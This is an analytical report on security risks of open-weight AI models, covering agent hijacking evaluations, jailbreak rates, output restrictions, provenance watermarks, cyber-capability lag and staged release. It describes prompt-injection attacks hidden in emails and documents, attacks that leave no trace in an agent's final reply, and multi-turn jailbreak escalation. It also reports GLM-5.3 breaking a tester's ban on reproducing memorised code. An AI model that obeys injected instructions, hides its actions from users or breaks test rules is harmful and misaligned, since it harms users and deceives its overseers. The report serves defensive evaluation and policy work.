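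A model can also behave in unwanted ways that nobody intended. Irregular tested whether Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could find flaws in open-source code, and in some tests forbade it to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A tester who checked only the answers would have missed the violations. GLM-5.3 also completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, whereas GLM-5.2 had completed none of Irregular's scenarios. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably such a model follows restrictions before giving it more access, and to monitor its reasoning and actions as well as its answers.

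Instructions in a prompt are therefore a weak security control. If a model must never delete customer records, the account it uses should not have permission to delete them.

### Agent hijacking

An agent that sorts a user's email has to read messages from strangers. One of those messages may contain an instruction to forward the user's files to an outside address, and the agent may follow it. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces this weakness to the design of current agents, which combine the developer's instructions and outside data into one input. Neither closed nor downloaded models can reliably distinguish an operator's instructions from those in a document.

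To measure agent hijacking, testers give an agent an ordinary task and place an attack in the data it has to read. They count the agent as hijacked if it carries out the attacker's task. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. NIST reports that, in a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details.

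An organisation cannot work out from a ratio alone how often hijacking succeeds, since 12% against 1% and 48% against 4% are both twelvefold differences. Press accounts of the full report give some of the rates. DeepSeek V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none, according to Cybernews. Ticong reports that DeepSeek R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. The hijacking results apply only to particular models, and a later Chinese model did much better, although the US Commerce Secretary cited the evaluation as evidence that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

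#### The GLM-5.2 test

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 used a private test called HijackEval, in which an agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers used attacks delivered through each of these three types of data to try to make the agent carry out four harmful tasks. For each model and each of the 12 combinations of task and data type, they used one set of scenarios to choose the most effective of 31 public attacks and another to measure its success. None of these attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2.

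CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. This test covered only one harmful task and one kind of data, with five independent runs. As in CAISI's safeguard tests, only the closed models had filters. The comparison is fair for what a customer gets from each model, but it does not show which models' weights are more resistant. An organisation might narrow the gap by adding its own filters.

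An earlier CAISI experiment shows why a score of zero against public attacks is only mildly reassuring. The strongest existing attack hijacked an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. These attacks also worked in three simulated settings they were not designed for, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the victim's system. The model dates from October 2024 and is long out of date, but attackers can still adapt their methods to newer models.

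When CAISI tried attacks for five harmful tasks 25 times each, the average success rate also rose, from 57% for a single attempt to 80% within 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have worked at least once, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time.

An attacker can also download the same weights that an organisation runs and search privately for an attack that works, so the organisation never sees the failed attempts. The search is less useful if the organisation has fine-tuned its copy or added filters, because the attacker is then practising on a different system.

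#### Results from a public contest

People can also find attacks that automated systems miss. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public contest, run by the company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

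Every model failed at least once, but some failed far more often than others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that more capable models were not consistently more resistant, so an organisation can't infer a model's security from its general test scores. Attacks that beat the more resistant models tended to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. Someone who uses a less resistant model is therefore also exposed to attacks developed against more resistant ones.

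Resistance can change as people find new attacks, so the organisers have repeated the contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds up to August 2026. Official assessments of new models do not always concentrate on resistance to hijacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focused on hacking ability, which helps with defending against other people's copies of Kimi K3 but does not show how easily an attacker could hijack an organisation's own copy.

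### When the user is the attacker

An organisation that offers a chatbot to the public also has to expect attacks from its users. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested eight open-weight models against such attacks in November 2025. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley et al., 2025) reports how often each model broke its safety rules in response to single prompts and in longer conversations.

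| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

The testers sent each model 1,024 single prompts. They also held conversations with the models, using methods such as starting with harmless questions and escalating gradually, or splitting a forbidden request into parts. The average attack success rate rose from about 13% with single prompts to 64% in conversations. Cisco describes the increase as between two and ten times, but its figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4.

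There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Cisco states in its disclaimer that the findings are meant partly to highlight "the value of professional AI security solutions". It used another AI model to judge the answers, and warns that this could produce errors in both directions. The study included no closed models, so it does not show that open-weight models are worse than closed ones. Cisco suggests that Google's emphasis on safety explains Gemma's low score in conversations, but Gemma was also the smallest model and may sometimes have lacked the ability to give a harmful answer.

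The difference between single prompts and conversations was large, and all eight models became easier to manipulate as a conversation went on. An organisation that tests its chatbot only with isolated questions will therefore probably overestimate how safe it is. The study mostly measured jailbreaks, so its rates are not comparable with CAISI's hijacking rates.

### Limiting the damage

No test can rule out a hidden behaviour or a successful hijack, so organisations also need to limit what a misbehaving model can do. The table lists a possible restriction for each of four harmful tasks that CAISI used in its early experiments.

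| What the attacker wants | Restriction | What the organisation gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails to everyone the user is meeting | A person approves outgoing messages | Automatic replies |
| A malicious script on the user's computer | The agent works on an isolated system and cannot download programs | Freedom to install new tools |
| A two-factor login code | The agent cannot open messages with login codes | Help with logging in |
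| Copies of the user's files, followed by deletion and a ransom demand | The agent cannot delete files or send them outside | Automatic filing and sharing |

Restrictions like these work even against new attacks, but they make agents less useful, and people who have to approve hundreds of routine actions may stop reading them. Approvers also need to see the actual message or command, not just the agent's summary, because the contest participants succeeded thousands of times in getting an agent to take a harmful action without revealing it in its final reply.

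Organisations should treat a model's output as untrusted, as DoorDash already does. For example, if a model writes a database command, separate software should check that the command is a permitted type before it runs. This protects the organisation whether harmful output results from a backdoor, a hijack or an ordinary mistake. It works less well for subtly harmful output, such as a program with a small security flaw, which can pass an automatic check and a hurried review.

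### Tracing where a model came from

Someone who discovers a backdoor in a popular model needs to know which modified models online are based on it. According to Cybernews, CAISI's 2025 report found more modified versions of Alibaba's models on Hugging Face than of Google's, Meta's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's combined. Casper and colleagues list provenance, the study of where models come from and where they go, as one of five areas where open-weight models need better technical tools.

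One method is to put a watermark in the weights. The developer chooses many weights at random, raises or lowers each by a tiny amount according to a secret pattern, and later checks whether another model contains the same pattern. The strength of the signal is roughly:

signal = (size of each change ÷ normal variation in the weights) × √(number of weights changed)

If each change is 1% of the normal variation but the developer changes a million weights, the signal is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 standard deviations, far too strong to be a coincidence. Light fine-tuning would probably leave much of the signal in place. Someone who suspects a watermark can try to hide it by changing the weights further, though large changes may damage the model.

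Investigators can also infer which model another was derived from without a watermark. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a modified model's weights stay much closer to the original's than to those of a separately trained model. Investigators need both sets of weights to compare them. If a company offers a model only through an online service, investigators have to compare its answers with those of known models, which is weaker evidence because models trained on similar data can answer alike. Comparing weights would also miss distillation, which copies a model's answers instead of its weights.

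Authorities could use these methods to estimate how many published models descend from a particular one, and to warn the people who run them when someone finds a flaw. If a supplier gives them access, they could also check whether it has correctly disclosed the model inside its product. They would not see copies that people run privately. They also could not tell from a model's ancestry whether it has a hidden behaviour, because someone could have added one at any stage, including the first.

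### Official advice on testing

CAISI's public advice on hijacking focuses on testing for it. CAISI recommends adapting attacks to the system under test, because resistance to known attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. It also suggests repeating attacks where a real attacker could do so, and reporting results for each harmful task separately, because an average can hide the most important result. In CAISI's five-task experiment, attacks that made the agent run a malicious script often succeeded and could have enabled many further attacks. Large-scale file theft succeeded less often but would still have been serious.

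Large companies can follow this advice, but a small hospital or local authority is unlikely to have staff who can invent new attacks on its agents. CAISI says public contests and comparative tests can help such users choose between models. But the centre has reportedly since stopped publishing its research, so organisations without their own testers may have to rely more on commercial ones such as Cisco and Irregular.

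## The time defenders have before a capability becomes public

A hospital without its own AI testers cannot find out what the newest models could do to its network. It depends on someone with access to those models to find the weaknesses first, and it needs time to install the fixes. Leading closed models have so far gained new hacking abilities months before open-weight models did. AISI describes this interval as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the strongest closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards.

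Capability evaluations of a closed model show which attacks will probably become easy to carry out, so cyber defenders can spend the following months fixing the flaws those attacks would exploit.

### A worked example

Whether the interval is long enough depends on how fast defenders work:

months to spare = lag − delay before defenders start − months needed to find and install fixes

Suppose a new closed model is very good at exploiting a common kind of software flaw, and defenders need six months to find such flaws in their systems, write fixes and install them. If an open-weight model reaches the same ability after seven months, defenders finish with a month to spare, but if it does so after four months, their systems are exposed for two months.

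| | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes take 6 months, immediate start | 1 month to spare | 2 months exposed |
| Fixes take 6 months, start 2 months late | 1 month exposed | 4 months exposed |
| Fixes take 3 months, immediate start | 4 months to spare | 1 month to spare |

Each day defenders start late reduces their time as much as a day cut from the lag, so it matters who gets access to the closed model and when. The example is simplified, since organisations don't all finish on the same day. Those that take a year to install a fix are exposed in every case shown. Theft of the closed model would also shorten the time defenders have.

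### AISI's measurement of the lag

AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in July 2026. It tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, looked for older closed models with similar results, and counted the months between the release dates.

The first test had 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years in security, 19 for those with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus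 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier.

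On long attacks, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading cyber models of its time. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore lagged the leading models by more than seven months. But an attacker would choose GLM-5.2, the better open-weight model, so its result matters more to defenders.

AISI concluded that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind. It had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability on par with Opus 4.6's, which supports the lower estimate.

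The open-weight models were also cheaper to run, at the prices their developers advertised:

| Work done | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on the network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| The same | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| The same | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

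AISI did not run the open-weight models through their developers' own services, so actual costs may differ.

### Why the true lag may be shorter or longer

AISI says its tests probably underestimate the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. Attackers can make that effort, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an idea of how much it can help. On a public software engineering test, agents that combined a model with the best outside software for planning and using tools did much better than the same models with minimal software. Historically, even the newest models with minimal software did not match the best agents built on the previous generation. The difference has recently shrunk, but an attacker with good software might still make up part of a lag of a few months.

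Price has a similar effect. AISI gave every model the same number of attempts, but an attacker is limited by budget. An attacker could run about two and a half tasks with GLM-5.2 for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

Other evidence suggests that the lag in real attacks is longer than 4 months. The lag was longer on simulated networks than on narrow tasks, and a real attack is more like the simulated networks. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few networks and doesn't show how the models would compare against a well-defended company.

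Memorised code may also distort the comparison. According to Help Net Security, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, and code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it distorts the measured lag only if open and closed models rely on memory to different degrees.

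The length of the lag is also a poor measure of how much weaker the open-weight models are. In the July 2026 blog post *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind in general ability. He thought the lag had shortened, but that "the months are denser now". If closed models improve faster, the same number of months covers a larger difference in ability.

### Has the lag survived the jump of April 2026?

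AISI matched the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models released no later than February 2026. Two months later, closed models improved sharply. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for the earlier GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

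#### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 had not made that jump by July. UK AISI and CAISI jointly found that it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

On ExploitBench, which tests building exploits for Chrome's V8 engine, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models scored 76.2%. Those models achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. The two institutes called their results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months.

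Still, one complete attack in ten attempts is enough to concern small organisations. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it access and tells it to attack.

#### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), compares the two models' ability to build complete exploits. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The difference is too small to show that either model is better, so the lag on this skill was between four and five months.

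GLM-5.3 also helped human researchers look for unknown flaws. In one session, it found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open weights, but Z.ai makes a similar claim about its model's ability. On its model page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" and that the model more than doubles GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation tests. Fasano and colleagues also report that CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September.

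The lag may be longer for complete attacks. Irregular compared GLM-5.3's results on multi-stage attacks with the progression it had seen in closed models since GPT-5.2, which came out eight months earlier. The leading closed models had also improved by August, so although GLM-5.3 caught up with one of April's best models in building exploits, it probably didn't catch up with the models that led the joint assessment in July.

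The way Z.ai improved the model makes future lags harder to predict. GLM-5.3, announced only two months after GLM-5.2, has the same base model, and all its gains came from additional training. Anyone with enough money and skill could have trained the public GLM-5.2 weights further during those months, so defenders' preparation time can end without a new release they would notice. GLM-5.3 is also fairly cheap to run for its capability because it has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3.

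#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers of open-weight models can lengthen the time defenders have. In October, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights by November 4. The company had removed cyber-related material from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without this and other precautions. Nobody had independently verified the results, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express.

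The reduction slightly more than halves the odds of success, yet K3.1 Pro still outperformed Kimi K3. Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Even if it meets that aim, it could publish a model equal to the best closed one, which would leave defenders no time to prepare.

### Early access for defenders

To use this interval, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026 instead of releasing it to everyone. The programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, says that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in important software. It adds that progress now depends on how fast people can verify, report and repair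 flaws rather than how fast they can find them.

Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects shows how large this backlog became. The figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

| Work on open-source flaws by May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model reported | 23,019 |
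| Of these, rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical flaws that people had checked | 1,752, over 90% of them genuine |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596, in 281 projects |
| Flaws confirmed as fixed | 97 |

Maintainers had fixed about 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or 6%. The programme was less than two months old, and some reports may have been only days old, so this figure probably understates the share they eventually fixed. But at a rate of 97 every seven weeks, they would have fixed only about 300 by the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Large companies can assign staff to repair their own products, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

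The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts the programme's claims. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls it odd that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and criticises Anthropic for not releasing details that outsiders could check. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to fixed flaws, and details of those would let outsiders judge how serious the findings were.

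Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Wider access lets defenders start sooner, but it can also increase the number of reports the same maintainers have to handle. Money and staff for repairs might therefore help more than additional scanning.

#### From a published fix to an installed one

A published fix protects only the people who install it, and it can help attackers find the flaw. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack systems that still run the old version.

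Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw, and the model combined the two flaws into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of work by the model, and cost $20.40.

Defenders therefore have several months to prepare only when attackers don't yet know about a flaw. Once a fix is public, an attacker with a downloaded model may need less than a day to exploit the flaw. An organisation that installs updates every three months can lose most of the benefit of someone else finding the flaw early.

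### Staged release

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can create extra preparation time by widening access gradually. Thinking Machines compares this with the usual practice for software flaws, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Its proposal includes these stages:

1. Selected defenders use the model through the developer's service to find weaknesses and repair them.
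2. Vetted defenders fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, for example to build tools that detect attacks.
3. Vetted safety researchers study the model's internal workings.
4. The public uses the model while the developer monitors it for patterns of misuse.
5. The developer publishes the weights.

The order can vary, and a model doesn't have to reach the last stage. At each step, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. Before publication, it could withdraw access if something went wrong. A model too risky to publish today could become safer to publish once defenders have repaired the systems it might attack.

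Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders need to work with a capable model to prepare for it, but that every increase in access also gives more people a chance to misuse it. The company's plan leaves the hardest decisions open: what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, what should stop a release, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. The company has promised a more detailed framework. Its Inkling models were a fairly easy case, because people could already download models at least as capable in the most dangerous fields.

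Z.ai used a short staged release for GLM-5.3. It announced the model on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, says that Z.ai did this testing with vetted security partners. The article contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

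A two-week delay would reduce the exposure in the worked example from two months to one and a half. That is a small gain for organisations that need six months, but it could be valuable for urgent repairs to widely used software. A single developer would find it hard to justify a much longer delay commercially, and the delay would lose its purpose if a rival published an equally capable model in the meantime.

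### Advice on hardening

Most organisations will never receive early access to a leading model, so governments also advise them on basic security. AISI reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in cybersecurity baselines and to use AI-enhanced defences. AISI considers this advice more pressing because defenders have little time before a capability becomes public.

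Baselines are ordinary measures such as installing updates promptly, requiring strong login procedures and limiting what each account can reach. Defenders can apply them without predicting which flaw an attacker will use. If an attack requires 32 steps, blocking one unavoidable step stops the rest. The simulated network had a deliberate path through all 32 steps and no one to interrupt the attack, so the results probably apply best to organisations that have neglected these measures.

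Government advice of this kind can be hard to follow. For example, a hospital may have equipment that it cannot update without the manufacturer's help or without taking it out of service. Within a few months, the hospital may only be able to separate that equipment from the rest of the network.

### Does restriction leave defenders without tools?

Restricting a model to protect defenders can also prevent some of them from using it. Schneier points out in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models to analyse the July 2026 attack on its systems, because both companies limit their models' cybersecurity functions. Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

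Schneier considers all attempts at control futile. National rules don't bind developers elsewhere, most controls don't affect models that people run themselves, and any American technical advantage lasts only a few months. He adds that better surrounding software can make a smaller model as useful as a leading one, and says the Czech company Aisle reproduced Mythos's vulnerability findings this way. He concludes that attackers will get capable models whatever the leading developers do, so restrictions mainly hurt defenders. He wants the American government to promise not to ban models with advanced hacking abilities.

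He is right that Hugging Face needed better access. A company under attack has no time to apply for permission, so early-access programmes should approve incident responders in advance, including those at smaller and foreign companies. Hugging Face would also have been worse off if no capable open-weight model had existed, and any plan to restrict open weights has to count the loss of that benefit.

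A temporary restriction may still help. In the same case, Hugging Face got useful help from a model several months behind the best closed ones, so defenders can still have useful models even if public access to the newest ones is delayed. Aisle's result is also weaker evidence than it first appears, since reproducing a finding can be much easier than making it if researchers already know where to look.

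Schneier and AISI agree that defenders' advantage lasts only months. They disagree about whether those months are useful, which depends on how many repairs defenders complete. Few fixes had been confirmed by May, which supports Schneier's scepticism. But giving everyone the model in April would have exposed the same unrepaired software sooner. A reasonable compromise would be to restrict the newest hacking abilities briefly and give access to a much wider range of defenders during that time.

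### Biology has no equivalent of a software update

AISI studied the lag only for hacking and warns against applying the figures to other abilities. Even if the lag in biology were the same, defenders would have more trouble using it. One maintainer can repair a program and send the fix to millions of computers, but nobody can correct a weakness in the human immune system this way. Developing, testing and producing a vaccine against a new pathogen can take longer than the 4 to 7 months defenders have in cybersecurity, and defenders may not know which pathogen to prepare for.

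There is some evidence that models already help beginners plan laboratory work. According to AISI, non-experts who used leading models to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as those who used only the internet. The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues found no measurable advantage in carrying out laboratory work. The difficulty of that work may give society more time than the test scores suggest, but nobody controls this protection, and better models could weaken it.

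Defenders can still intervene at a few points in biology. In Transformer, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose more rigorous screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which people may need to build a pathogen. A screening company could add a newly recognised danger to its checks fairly quickly, so screening is closer to a software update than a vaccine is. Screening works only if nearly all suppliers take part, because a buyer turned away by one can try another. If developers of open-weight models filtered dangerous biology out of their training data, governments might have more time to get the remaining suppliers to take part.
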